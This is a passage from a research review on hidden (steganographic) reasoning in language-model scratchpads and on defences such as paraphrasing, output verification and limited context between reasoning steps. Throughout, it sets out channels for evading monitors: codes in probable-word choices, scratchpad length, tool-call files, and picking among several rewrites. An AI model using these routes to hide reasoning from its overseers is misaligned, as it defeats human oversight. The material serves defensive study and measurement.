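Lowering the sampling temperature reduces a text's entropy given the question, which falls to zero at temperature 0. Another common setting restricts sampling to the 50 most probable tokens, which limits each token to 5.6 bits, compared with 17 for a full vocabulary of 150,000.

These settings constrain an intruder who interferes with sampling, but they do little about hidden reasoning, because the model assigns the probabilities itself and can make the code word the most probable token. The fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo that recorded an election year in their opening phrase should have done so just as well at temperature 0, and perhaps better, since random sampling only adds noise to such a code.

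A list of permitted tokens would constrain the model only if it came from a separate trusted model. Rinberg and colleagues describe a looser filter of this type, in which a reference model trained on ordinary traffic flags text to which it assigns low probability. An adversary can evade this filter by encoding information only in choices between probable words. Even with a strict list of two permitted tokens at every position, a scratchpad of 1,000 tokens could carry 1,000 bits.

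### Checking outputs against the declared model

Rinberg and colleagues mainly aim to stop the theft of model weights. An attacker who controls the server that runs a model could hide the model's weights, piece by piece, in ordinary replies to users. In their defence, a second, isolated server checks a random sample of replies against what the declared model would have written.

This is possible because the randomness in sampling can be reproduced. In one common method, the software uses a starting number called a seed to generate a random value for every token in the vocabulary, adds these values to the model's scores, and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can regenerate the same values. The two machines may still occasionally pick different tokens when the top two are almost tied, because computers round off numbers and the order of the additions affects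 the rounding.

The verifier scores each token by estimating how likely an honest server would have been to produce it, using a method developed in a companion paper, *DiFR* (2025). This takes one pass over the finished text, which is several times faster than generating it. At each position the verifier accepts a set of plausible tokens, so an attacker who wants to avoid detection can convey at most log₂ of the set's size, in bits, with each token. Adding these limits over the whole reply gives a cap on the hidden bits that holds for any encoding the attacker uses.

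In the researchers' experiments, only about 2% of tokens were near-ties. If each of these had two acceptable outcomes, and the attacker could not search for replies with more of them, the cap would be about 20 bits per 1,000 tokens. The researchers call this a simplified picture, since an attacker might find prompts that produce more near-ties. On replies to 500 real user prompts, their full method cut what an attacker could smuggle out of Qwen3-30B-A3B to less than 0.5%, with a false-positive rate below 1%. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

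None of this stops a model from reasoning covertly. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme offers no protection when leaking information is the model's intended behaviour. If the declared model has learned a code, the verifier will run the same weights with the same seed, get the same coded text, and accept it. Verification would be more useful on the paraphraser, where it could confirm that the rewrites came from the frozen model and that nobody chose its random values. Without that confirmation, any measurement of the paraphraser might not apply to the system in use.

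The cap also depends on an honest verifier, complete logs, samples that the attacker can't predict, and trusted randomness. An attacker who could choose the seeds could send information through that choice, and every token would look normal.

### Channels outside the text

The data-processing inequality applies only if all the information about the message that reaches the next step comes through the rewritten text. Leaving the original activations in the model's cache would violate this condition, and there are less obvious ways to violate it.

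A scratchpad's length can carry hidden bits through paraphrasing, because a paraphraser that rewrites chunks one at a time doesn't change how many there are. If a scratchpad can have between 1 and 64 chunks, the number of chunks alone can carry 6 bits. The length of each chunk can carry more if long chunks get long rewrites. A count of all permitted scratchpads would include these bits, but a count of the wording within each chunk would not.

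Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker can't use timing, memory access or power consumption to send information. Timing matters less for hidden reasoning than for theft, because a model reading its own scratchpad can't detect the pauses between tokens. Timing can still carry hidden information if a clock reading enters the context, for example through timestamps in a program's output.

A model that can use other software through tool calls might save a note to a file and read it back a few steps later. The note never passes through the paraphraser, and it can carry as many bits as the file holds. The choice of tool, the order of calls and the exact wording of a search query can also carry information. Rewriting tool calls is risky because file names and code often have to be exact.

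If the reasoning model can reject a rewrite and get another, it can choose the version that best encodes its hidden message. Choosing among eight rewrites can add as many as 3 hidden bits after paraphrasing.

An overseer can cap the hidden bits in each channel and add the caps together, but the total leaves out any channel the overseer hasn't listed.

### Proved ceilings and measured capacities

The 12-bit limit on the number-and-label format is proven, so it would hold even against a code that nobody has invented yet, provided the software enforces the format and no information bypasses it. Such limits tend to be far higher than what a model could really use, because they count every possible output as a potential signal, including the honest content.

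Measured capacity depends on the codes tested. If a decoder recovers 1.2 bits from rewritten text, the channel can carry at least that much, and a better code might carry more. Roger and Greenblatt treat their measurements as an upper bound only by assuming that their codes are at least as good as any a language model could use.

They think so because their encoders and decoders are programs that can call language models any number of times, run long calculations and share secret settings in advance. A model writing a scratchpad has none of these advantages, and it would have to discover the code during training. But they concede that an advanced model with a long training run might exploit regularities in language that human programmers can't easily find. That concern has grown since 2023, when their encoders used GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and testing with human-designed codes can't settle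 it.

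## How much hidden information survives rewriting?

Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 test is still the main attempt to measure how much hidden information survives rewriting. They used 256 questions from AlpacaEval and 254 from AQUA-RAT. AlpacaEval's instructions are open-ended, so a writer has many places to hide bits, in both the content and the wording. AQUA-RAT's maths questions leave fewer, and a paraphraser can preserve most of a good solution by keeping a few key steps. GPT-3.5-Turbo did the paraphrasing, sometimes with access to the question and sometimes without.

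The experiments covered six hiding schemes. Two were watermarks adapted to carry a message, which ran on Llama-2-7B-Chat because watermarking needs access to the model's token probabilities. The other four used prompts to get GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo to hide the message in the opening sentence, in a stated age, in invented acronyms, or by a method the model devised itself. The opening sentence could carry 4 bits, while the acronym and self-devised schemes were each tested with 30-bit messages.

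### Where the 3-bit figure comes from

Some schemes hid several bits per answer without making the answers noticeably worse. After rewriting, nearly all of them carried less than 2 bits. Only the acronyms and the self-devised methods still carried more than 1 bit, and these lowered answer quality the most. Roger and Greenblatt count this in the defence's favour, because training would tend to eliminate a habit that makes answers worse. But part of the drop in quality came from the prompt for the self-devised methods, which required a structured data format that lowered quality by itself.

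The headline result, 3 bits per KB of text, is a cautious conversion of the measured 2 bits per answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to the maths questions averaged 748 bytes, so 2 bits per answer is 2.7 bits per KB. Its AlpacaEval answers averaged 1,310 bytes, which gives only 1.5 bits per KB.

The hidden information that survived rewriting is about half a percent of the entropy ceiling of roughly 615 bits per KB. That comparison makes rewriting look more effective than it was, because none of the schemes came close to the ceiling even before rewriting. Thirty bits is less than 6% of the entropy of an average maths answer. The test shows that rewriting removed most of a small amount of hidden information, but not how it would affect a scheme that used much more of the available entropy.

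A later experiment suggests that such schemes are fragile. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested one that hid a bit in every token of answers up to about 270 tokens long. The answers were rewritten with Gemma-2-2B-IT, a model small enough to run on a laptop. None of the 104 messages in the main comparison survived intact. Of the 946 bits the decoder extracted from the rewrites, 469 were correct, about what guessing would give.

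### How an obvious code gets past a paraphraser

Invented acronyms did better than subtler schemes even though they are conspicuous. The nq(1 − q) estimate from earlier, which assumes that the reader and the paraphraser each independently spot an n-bit message a fraction q of the time, explains why. With 30-bit messages and q at 0.1, the reader would spot the message and the paraphraser would miss it 9% of the time. The average would be 2.7 bits per answer, which is above the 2-bit level.

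The estimate changes a great deal if the two models differ in ability:

| Reader spots the message | Paraphraser spots the message | Average bits through, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 10% of the time | 2.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10% | 24.3 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.3 |

If both models improve together from 10% to 50%, the leak gets worse. The fourth row is the most worrying for a scratchpad, because an overseer deliberately picks a weak paraphraser, while the reader is the same model that wrote the code and so can recognise it. The assumption that the two models detect messages independently also matters, because nothing gets through if the paraphraser detects every message the reader would have detected.

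The average of 2.7 bits also overstates how useful the surviving information would be for hidden reasoning. The bits either all survive or are all lost, and each step in a chain of reasoning depends on the result before it. At a 9% success rate, two results in a row would both survive less than 1% of the time. A model could repeat each result in several places, but that would make the code easier to notice.

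### What a suspicion check adds

A suspicion check, an evaluator that penalises odd-looking text during training, can be useful even if it misses most hidden messages. If it flagged an odd acronym one time in ten, it would still penalise a model about a thousand times over ten thousand such answers. A paraphraser, however, has only one chance to remove each message before the reader sees it.

In Roger and Greenblatt's trial, acronyms could avoid the penalty only if they carried no more than about 2 bits per answer. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that a model would find it very difficult to hide more than 3 bits per KB, but this conclusion depends on the penalty and on a paraphraser that sees the question. A developer who rewrites scratchpads without either cannot assume the 3-bit figure applies.

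Running the paraphraser only on text that a detector has flagged would take less compute, but this failed when Dimgba and Williams tested it. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct write answers, with messages of one to four bits hidden in the choice of synonyms. When Gemma-2-2B-IT paraphrased every answer, it prevented full recovery of 103 of the 104 messages. It prevented full recovery of only 1 when it paraphrased just the answers flagged by a detector tuned to raise few false alarms.

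At that setting, the detector flagged only 1 of the 104 answers that contained a synonym message, so the other 103 messages got through without being paraphrased. The paraphraser itself had not become any worse. The detector also flagged 1 of 104 answers that contained no message, so it was no better at finding synonym messages than picking answers at random. It did much better on messages hidden in every token, flagging 51 of 104, and its overall score across all types of message looked respectable. An overseer who saw only the overall score would have missed the failure on synonym messages.

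A more sensitive detector setting stopped 72 of the 104 synonym messages, but it also rewrote 35 of 104 answers that contained no message. With that many false alarms, selective rewriting has little advantage over rewriting everything. The test used short answers rather than scratchpads, and the detector was a simple statistical classifier. Still, the safer design is to rewrite everything and use the suspicion check as a separate penalty.

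Dimgba and Williams also compared a paraphraser that always rewrites a given text the same way with one that samples at random. Randomness should help in theory, but they saw no benefit. Messages survived 10 of 312 random rewrites (about 3%) and 1 of 104 fixed ones (about 1%). These counts are too small to show that randomness hurts.

A check might work better if the model running it reasoned for longer. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* tests this on the coin-flip scratchpads that used stand-in words for heads and tails. The researchers forced an outside model to keep reasoning about each scratchpad up to a set number of tokens. With more tokens, it worked out the code more often, and the original model's advantage over it shrank. The code had only two words, and the approach may not scale to harder codes.

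### What the 2023 test left out

Roger and Greenblatt designed every scheme by hand and describe them as quite simple. They suggest that fine-tuning a model to hide as much information as possible might produce better ones. Even with the extra tools they gave the encoders, six schemes are a small sample of what a model might find in a long training run.

The researchers also left out attacks that the paraphraser could learn to resist with further training, but they never did that training. The 3-bit figure therefore doesn't cover every attack that might work against the paraphraser they tested.

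The result may not hold for a model trained with a fixed paraphraser in place. Schulz notes that such a model could learn encodings that survive the paraphrasing.

Another gap is that both datasets consist of single questions with answers of about a page or less. Roger and Greenblatt say that code and scientific papers might be harder to paraphrase, but they didn't test either. They also didn't test long agent tasks, where small amounts of hidden information add up. At 3 bits per KB, 500 KB of reasoning could carry 1,500 hidden bits.

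The little evidence about code is discouraging. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports a trial with ChatDev, in which several AI agents write software together. The agents attempted five small programs, ten times each. Without paraphrasing, 15 of the 50 attempts passed. Only 4 passed when a paraphraser rewrote the agents' messages, and only 3 when it was also given the context of the task. Some hidden channels survived the paraphrasing, but the report does not give their capacity in bits. With so few attempts the exact numbers mean little, but the defence did poorly both at keeping the code working and at removing hidden information.

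The gap in ability between the two models also matters. GPT-3.5-Turbo was one generation behind GPT-4 and could follow most of what GPT-4 wrote. If the strongest model that developers trust is several generations behind the model they want to check, it will miss more of the hidden information and damage more of the reasoning. A test with one pair of models can't show how quickly these problems grow as the gap widens.

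### Has anyone repeated it?

No one appears to have published a replication of the 3-bit figure with current models. The closest work is a small experiment in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026), which uses Roger and Greenblatt's capacity formula and gets a much higher number.

Shportko had Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, use word associations to hide three bits in each sentence of passages from a novel. The decoder decoded 95.7% of sentences correctly before paraphrasing and 54.8% afterwards, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Shportko calculates that paraphrasing reduced the hidden information from about 39 to 14 bits per KB.

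The conversion is rough because it combines a figure in bits per KB with a success rate per sentence. Applying the formula to single sentences gives 2.6 bits before paraphrasing and 0.7 after, so a little over a quarter of the information survived. By either calculation, a much larger share survived rewriting than in 2023.

The 3-bit and 14-bit figures come from different setups, so the gap between them doesn't show that the figure rose as models improved. The 14-bit test used sentences from a novel instead of scratchpads, and the paraphraser had no question it could use to judge which details were irrelevant. One family of models did the hiding, rewriting and decoding, an arrangement that a trusted paraphraser is supposed to avoid. The type of scheme may matter most, because the associations of a sentence are close to its meaning, and a paraphraser that keeps the meaning will tend to keep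 them too.

### Information in the reasoning itself

All rewriting defences preserve information that is part of the scratchpad's visible meaning, since a paraphraser that changed the meaning would ruin the scratchpad. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out one consequence for paraphrasers that run only occasionally. A model could reason covertly for a long stretch and then write the result into the visible meaning. The next rewrite would destroy the hidden intermediate steps but preserve the result.

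Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that information carried by the kind of reasoning step a model takes survives ordinary rewriting better than information carried by its wording. They also tested a defence, which was to tell the paraphraser which behaviour to flatten. It had to remove any sign of that behaviour from each step and keep the rest of the meaning. They tried this on 198 graduate-level science questions from a set called GPQA, with messages averaging between 4 and 5 bits per scratchpad:

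| Model | Messages recovered after ordinary rewriting | After targeted rewriting | Estimated bits per scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 41% | 4.3, falling to 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 92% | 20% | 3.6, falling to 0.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89% | 20% | 3.8, falling to 0.3 |

Recovery fell by 58 to 72 percentage points. The last column comes from putting the recovery rates and average message lengths into the 2023 formula, and is not in the paper. The formula tends to underestimate, but treating each bit as a separate channel gives much the same answer for targeted rewriting, between 0.2 and 0.7 bits. Targeted rewriting therefore brought the channel below the 2-bit level, while ordinary rewriting left it well above. Zhou and May don't give the scratchpad lengths, so these figures can't be converted to bits per KB.

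Ordinary rewriting often failed to remove even messages tied to particular words, the kind it is supposed to stop. Across the four models tested, 76% to 90% of these messages were still readable on the science questions, and 12% to 78% on the MATH-500 problems. The paraphraser's setup made it less likely to remove them, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with those from 2023. It was a copy of the model that wrote the text, ran at temperature 0, and was told to keep all of the content. The words may also have carried meaning that a faithful rewrite had to keep. A weaker, separate model that saw the question might have removed more.

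Changing the paraphraser had unpredictable effects on messages encoded in the choice of reasoning step type. When Zhou and May had MiMo-V2.5-Pro rewrite the other models' scratchpads, message recovery on the science questions stayed within about 9 points of its earlier level. On MATH-500, it fell by 38 points for one model and rose by 29 for another. Capacity measured with one paraphraser is therefore a poor guide to capacity with another.

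The larger problem with targeted rewriting is that the paraphraser has to know what to look for. Zhou and May gave theirs the exact definition of the behaviour that carried the message, and they tested only one behaviour. An overseer who suspects a hidden channel but doesn't know its form could try to remove every behaviour that looks optional. But that would also remove much of the useful reasoning, such as checking a result or noticing that an approach might fail.

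Training can partly overcome this problem. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* reports that a paraphraser learned to turn stand-in words back into "heads" and "tails" without being told the code. Its rewrites nearly eliminated the original model's advantage over an outside reader, and the original model could still use the rewritten text. However, the paraphraser was trained on scratchpads that the researchers knew were encoded.

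## What does limiting the context between steps add?

Limiting the context between steps reduces how much earlier text the later steps read, whereas paraphrasing changes the text itself. In an ordinary scratchpad, every new token can depend on everything before it, so a result hidden in the first paragraph is still available in the last. Task decomposition avoids this by splitting a question into subquestions and giving each one to a separate instance of the model, which sees only what it needs. Chunked reasoning keeps a single line of thought but restarts it at intervals, with only the question and a short passage carried over from the earlier reasoning.

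### Hiding as a routing problem

Suppose a company wants a model to recommend one of two suppliers. One instance finds each supplier's list price in a brochure, a second converts the prices to pounds, a third adds tax and delivery, and a fourth compares the totals. Suppose the first instance also works out something from the brochure that would change the recommendation, and hides it in its answer. The fourth instance doesn't receive that answer, so the second and third would have to recognise the hidden information and pass it on, each in a reply that also looks like honest work on its own subquestion. If the software passes on only a number in a standard form, the number itself is almost the only place to hide anything, and changing it would make the arithmetic visibly wrong.

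Schulz describes this as a routing problem. To hide information, the model has to put it in exactly those parts of the visible reasoning that will reach the instances that need it, and the visible reasoning still has to make sense. Schulz's claim is an argument rather than an experimental result. The closest evidence Schulz cites is an experiment by Sandoval and Rushing in which decomposition made it easier for a trusted model to monitor an untrusted one, which is a different benefit.

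Schulz also discusses a stricter structure, where the model first writes an algorithm, such as a decision tree, and then uses its reasoning only to fill in the inputs. Any hidden reasoning would then have to lead to the same answer as the visible reasoning. He warns that structures like these could greatly reduce performance and may not work for general problem solving.

The routing argument is weaker if the untrusted model writes the subquestions, because it then controls what each instance sees and can hide information in the subquestions. The instances normally share the same weights, so if one can use a code, they all can. A developer could have a trusted model or a fixed program split the task instead, but if the trusted model is weak, it may split a hard problem badly.

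### An early test of decomposition

The main measurements come from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which tested a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. To answer whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, the model would write two subquestions, one about each band's founding year. Separate instances answered these without seeing each other's subquestion or the original question. The main instance received the answers, updated its list of subquestions, and repeated the process until it had enough information to answer the original question. A final prompt combined the original question with all the subquestions and answers.

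The researchers compared this with an ordinary scratchpad and with an intermediate version in which the model wrote the same kind of subquestions and answers in one continuous context. They used 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets.

| Measure | Ordinary scratchpad | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
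| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

The middle column helps separate the effects of the format from those of isolation. Writing subquestions reduced accuracy very little and accounted for most of the increase in sensitivity to planted mistakes. Isolating the instances lowered accuracy by another 3.8 points, but it was also what made the model less easily swayed by a user's suggestion. With worked examples in the prompt but no reasoning, the model scored 79.7%, so an ordinary scratchpad added 6.3 points and the isolated version added only a third as much. Part of the loss came from subquestions that made no sense out of context, which the main instance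 sometimes repeated instead of fixing.

In another test, the researchers made "A" the correct answer in every worked example. This barely affected any of the three methods, so isolation's advantage didn't extend to every kind of bias.

These measures are weak evidence about hidden reasoning, because a planted mistake could disrupt encoded reasoning as easily as honest reasoning. The design also left an obvious way to pass hidden information between steps, because the main instance could see all its earlier subquestions and every answer it had received. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, and they were unsure whether training a model to decompose questions would reduce the loss of accuracy.

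### Chunked reasoning with a fixed handoff

Chunked reasoning has had more recent tests, although mostly from researchers trying to save computing power. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, introduced a system called Delethink and did not test it for hidden reasoning. ("Markovian" means that each step depends only on the current state and not on the full history.) In its main configuration, Delethink works as follows:

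1. The model reasons for up to about 8,000 tokens.
2. The software clears the context, including the cached activations.
3. It builds a new prompt from the question, the first 100 tokens of the scratchpad, which may contain a plan, and the most recent 4,000 or so.
4. The model writes up to 4,000 more tokens, and the process repeats until it answers or has used about 24,000 tokens in total.

The researchers trained R1-Distill 1.5B, a small open-weight reasoning model, to solve competition maths problems this way. They also trained a copy that could see its whole scratchpad, with the same 24,000-token budget. The chunked model scored higher than this copy on three sets of competition problems and matched or slightly beat it on science and coding questions. A third copy, limited to 8,000 tokens in total, scored 5.5% lower than the chunked model. The chunked model therefore benefited from reasoning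 that spanned several restarts.

When the researchers halved the chunk and handoff sizes, so that about 2,000 tokens carried over, accuracy fell slightly. Halving both again lowered accuracy throughout training, although the model still improved on its starting point.

Larger models could reason in chunks without any training for it. With 16,000-token contexts, GPT-OSS-120B solved 161 of the GPQA science questions, compared with 159 with no limit. Shrinking the handoff, the text carried from one chunk to the next, affected some models more than others. With 8,000-token contexts, R1-Distill models did about as well with a 1,000-token handoff as with a 7,000-token one, but Qwen3-30B-A3B needed the larger handoffs on maths and coding. With 2,000-token contexts, untrained R1-Distill models almost never finished within their budget.

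Crosswords were harder because the solver has to remember every word it has already filled in. Chunked reasoning did about as well as a full scratchpad on 7×7 puzzles but fell behind on 14×14 puzzles. A fixed handoff may suit maths unusually well, since a few intermediate results are often enough to continue.

As a defence, Delethink's handoff has serious gaps. It copies text word for word, so any hidden code in that text survives. In the main configuration, the handoff is as long as the text the model has written since the previous restart, so the model loses only older material. The model can easily route hidden information to later steps, because the handoff always goes to the same place and the model can learn in training which tokens will carry over. The first 100 tokens appear in every later prompt, so anything hidden there stays available to the end.

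In a related method, the model writes a summary at the end of each chunk and continues from the summary. *InftyThink+* (2026) trains a model to reason this way using reinforcement learning, again mainly for efficiency. A summary would suit a defence better than a copied passage because it is short and self-contained, so a paraphraser can rewrite it and a person can check it.

### Answering from the scratchpad alone

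The handoffs in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) are much shorter, at 50 to 150 tokens. The model reads a question and writes a scratchpad, then the software removes the question and the model has to answer from the scratchpad alone. The researchers wanted the answer to depend on the written reasoning, and they considered the possibility of hidden encoding.

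With 100-token scratchpads, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that couldn't see the question when it answered solved 57.1% of grade-school maths problems, compared with 63.3% for a version that could. Across five sets of questions, the averages were 66.6% without the question and 70.2% with it. The largest gap was on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where the scores were 55.5% and 68.7%. The version that couldn't see the question did slightly better on two of the sets.

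Both versions had the same length limit, so these gaps measure the accuracy lost by taking the question away, not by shortening the scratchpad. A defence against hidden reasoning doesn't need to take the question away. Some of the gap on the maths problems may also come from the training method. Removing one term from the training objective raised accuracy on those problems to 62.2%, although it lowered the average across all five sets.

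The evidence against hidden encoding is indirect. Scratchpads written by Llama also helped other models predict the answers, including GPT-2, which is too weak to decode a sophisticated code. This shows that the text contains information other models can use, but it could also contain information that only Llama can use, so it doesn't confirm that the reasoning is in ordinary language, as the researchers conclude. Damaging the scratchpads in various ways lowered accuracy by an average of 8.9 points more for models that couldn't see the question than for models that could. This shows that the models without the question relied on the text, but not that a reader could understand all of it. Viteri and colleagues don't claim full faithfulness, and note that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification for it.

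### How much fits in 100 tokens

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a 100-token handoff can carry at most about 1,560 bits. Allowing shorter handoffs adds almost nothing, because there are far fewer of them. This limit holds for any encoding scheme, but it counts every possible string, including gibberish.

Ordinary prose can hold much less information. At about 4 bytes per token, 100 tokens take up 0.4 KB. Roger and Greenblatt measured about 615 bits of entropy per KB in ordinary answers, so 100 tokens would hold about 250 bits, though less predictable text could hold more.

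If a trusted paraphraser rewrites the handoff, and the 2023 result of at most 3 hidden bits per KB carries over, about 1.2 bits remain. The same calculation for longer handoffs gives:

| Handoff length | Absolute limit | Entropy of ordinary text | After rewriting, if the 2023 result holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1,560 bits | about 250 bits | about 1 bit |
| 1,000 tokens | 15,600 bits | about 2,500 bits | about 12 bits |
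| 4,000 tokens | 62,400 bits | about 9,800 bits | about 48 bits |

Most tests of chunked reasoning used handoffs of 1,000 tokens or more. Delethink's standard handoff is close to the bottom row and doesn't include rewriting, so it leaves room for thousands of hidden bits. The 100-token row matches the scratchpads that Viteri and colleagues used for maths, but those problems were fairly easy and involved only one handoff. It is still an open question whether a model could do long, difficult reasoning through a series of 100-token handoffs.

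### A length limit with and without rewriting

A 100-token limit alone does little to stop a model from passing a hidden result to the next chunk. In the shell game with five cups, recording the ball's position takes only 2.3 bits, so a text with room for 250 hidden bits could carry more than a hundred such results.

Limiting the context prevents hidden information from accumulating across steps. Suppose a model writes 100 chunks of 100 tokens each, a paraphraser rewrites every chunk, and all of them stay in the model's context. If each rewritten chunk carries 1.2 hidden bits, about 120 are available by the end. If the context for each new chunk contains only the question and the latest rewritten handoff, only about 1.2 hidden bits are available at any step, however long the reasoning continues.

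Older results also become harder to preserve. Something hidden in chunk 1 must get through ten handoffs to reach chunk 11, and the data-processing inequality means no later step can recover what an earlier rewrite destroyed. A result with an even chance of surviving each rewrite has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving all ten. A short handoff also leaves little space for extra copies of a result.

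The two measures can also work against each other. Schulz warns that training a model to shorten its reasoning may lead it to develop a compressed language that people can't read. Aghajohari and colleagues speculate that limited context might encourage a model to use tokens that stand for broader ideas, although they hadn't observed this. Dense text gives a paraphraser fewer optional words to change and more content to preserve. The 1-bit estimate comes from ordinary answers with plenty of padding, so it may be too low for a dense summary. In *Hand and Brain*, researchers trained models to hide information, and paraphrasing failed to remove it in every case they could measure.

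Having the trusted model read the whole chunk and write the 100-token summary would help with this. If the reasoning model writes it, that model chooses which facts to include, and a faithful paraphraser will preserve the choice. But the trusted model would have to understand the reasoning well enough to pick out what the next step needs. On some tasks, the software could pass on only a number and a label, as in the 12-bit format described earlier. That limit is about 130 times tighter than 100 tokens of free text, and it doesn't depend on how well a paraphraser works.

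## Do current models rely on hidden information in their scratchpads?

Besides acting as a defence, paraphrasing can test whether a model hides anything in its scratchpad. A faithful rewrite of the scratchpad should lower the model's accuracy if that accuracy depends on the exact wording, but should make little difference if it depends only on the text's visible meaning.

A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that there was a code, because the paraphraser may have made mistakes or the new style may have confused the model. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) deals with this by comparing a model's sensitivity to rewriting with that of the same model before the training under suspicion. It also uses two other interventions, removing the scratchpad and replacing it with unrelated filler. Together they should separate most of the possible sources of accuracy:

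| Where the accuracy comes from | Scratchpad removed | Scratchpad rewritten | Replaced with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning in the visible text | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Hidden reasoning in the wording | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Extra forward passes, whatever the text | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| An answer fixed in advance | Little change | Little change | Little change |
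| Hidden reasoning in the visible meaning | Falls | Little change | Falls |

The middle three rows follow the paper's predictions, and the other two are based on the same logic. Ordinary reasoning and reasoning hidden in the text's visible meaning produce identical results, so they can't be distinguished even by combining all three interventions.

### The 2023 test

Lanham and colleagues ran an early version of the test on their 175-billion-parameter model. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from school science to algebra, and collected 100 scratchpads for each question. The scratchpads averaged four sentences. A language model paraphrased the first sentence of each, then the first two, and so on. The paraphrasing model didn't see the question, which reduced the risk that it would steer the text towards a correct answer. The original model then finished the scratchpad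 from the paraphrase and answered. The researchers chose this design over paraphrasing whole scratchpads because the last few sentences usually state the answer, which the model would have repeated.

Accuracy after paraphrasing closely matched the original accuracy on almost all the question sets, no matter how much of the scratchpad the researchers paraphrased. They concluded that the scratchpad's particular wording was unlikely to explain the benefit of writing one.

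However, the scratchpad helped little on most of the question sets. It raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on the algebra problems, but by less than 5 points on six other sets, and it lowered accuracy on the eighth. If a scratchpad adds only 2 points, losing a hidden code would have little visible effect on accuracy, so most of the evidence comes from the algebra problems. The model also wrote the rest of the scratchpad itself after each paraphrase, so it could have redone any short hidden computation.

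In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the scratchpads with rows of dots, some as long as the longest scratchpad for that question. This gave the model extra forward passes but no text to reason with. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the sets, and it fell slightly on two.

### Training a model on rewritten scratchpads

The 2023 model had learned from human preferences, and its scratchpads were a few sentences long. Later reasoning models went through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and write far more. In Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), Fabien Roger, the co-author of the 2023 capacity study, tested one of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experiment had four steps:

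1. Roger took 10,000 scratchpads from an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training). All were about mathematics, and all were correct.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each scratchpad, sampling at temperature 1 and following rules that standardised the writing.
3. Roger fine-tuned the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the version from before reinforcement learning, to imitate the rewritten scratchpads and their final answers. He fine-tuned a second copy on the originals.
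4. Both copies answered 1,500 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Each wrote its own scratchpad from beginning to end, with no paraphraser involved.

If the original scratchpads had stored results in their wording, many of the rewritten ones would contain steps that no longer followed from the text before them. These would be harder to learn from, so a model trained on them should score lower. Roger also considered the more direct test of rewriting each paragraph during generation, but interrupting the model lowers its accuracy even when nothing is hidden.

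The two copies had very similar accuracy. Roger repeated the comparison with four weaker base models. Their scores were much lower overall, but training on the rewrites instead of the originals again made little difference.

Before training, Roger discarded any scratchpad and its rewrite if the rewrite was more than 25% longer or shorter than the original. This removed about 10% of the scratchpads. The filter makes the comparison fairer, but it could also have removed the scratchpads that were hardest to paraphrase.

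The rewrites sometimes changed the meaning. In one example, the original model correctly worked out that csc 330° is −2 and then decided to double-check. The paraphraser turned this into "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation." The copy trained on the rewrites picked up the habit. On the same problem, it correctly found that sin 330° is −1/2, declared this wrong and tried something else. Accuracy barely fell despite such damage, which suggests that the model didn't depend much on precise phrasing. Some of the small drop probably came from errors like these rather than from the loss of a hidden code.

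Results were slightly worse when Roger cut the scratchpads into chunks and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite them using a somewhat different prompt. The rewritten text was less consistent in style, so it should have disrupted a code more thoroughly. Roger did not apply the length filter here, and he says the true disadvantage of chunked rewriting is slightly larger than his results suggest. He thinks the effect is real because it appeared with several base models.

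This result is the most consistent with hidden reasoning, but there are also ordinary explanations. An inconsistent style is harder to imitate, and the chunked rewrites had odd flaws. For example, one geometry solution included the sentence "This doesn't help with X" although the problem had no X, apparently because the paraphraser had copied a placeholder from its instructions.

Another weakness is that the paraphraser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came from the same family as the model under test and was only slightly older. Roger agreed that this wasn't ideal, but he had found it very hard to get the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to paraphrase long texts. He said he would be very surprised if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had recognised and kept a code used by its successor.

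### Deleted words, empty scratchpads and counting

Roger also deleted words at random from the training scratchpads, a cruder way to break a fragile code. He tested this on only one of the weaker base models. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. It made no significant difference whether he deleted words from the originals or the rewrites.

If the originals had contained a fragile code that rewriting removed, the deletions should have hurt the originals more than the rewritten versions. But Roger calls the evidence ambiguous, because base models have trouble imitating badly damaged text. The large drop at 20% could easily hide a small difference between the originals and the rewritten versions.

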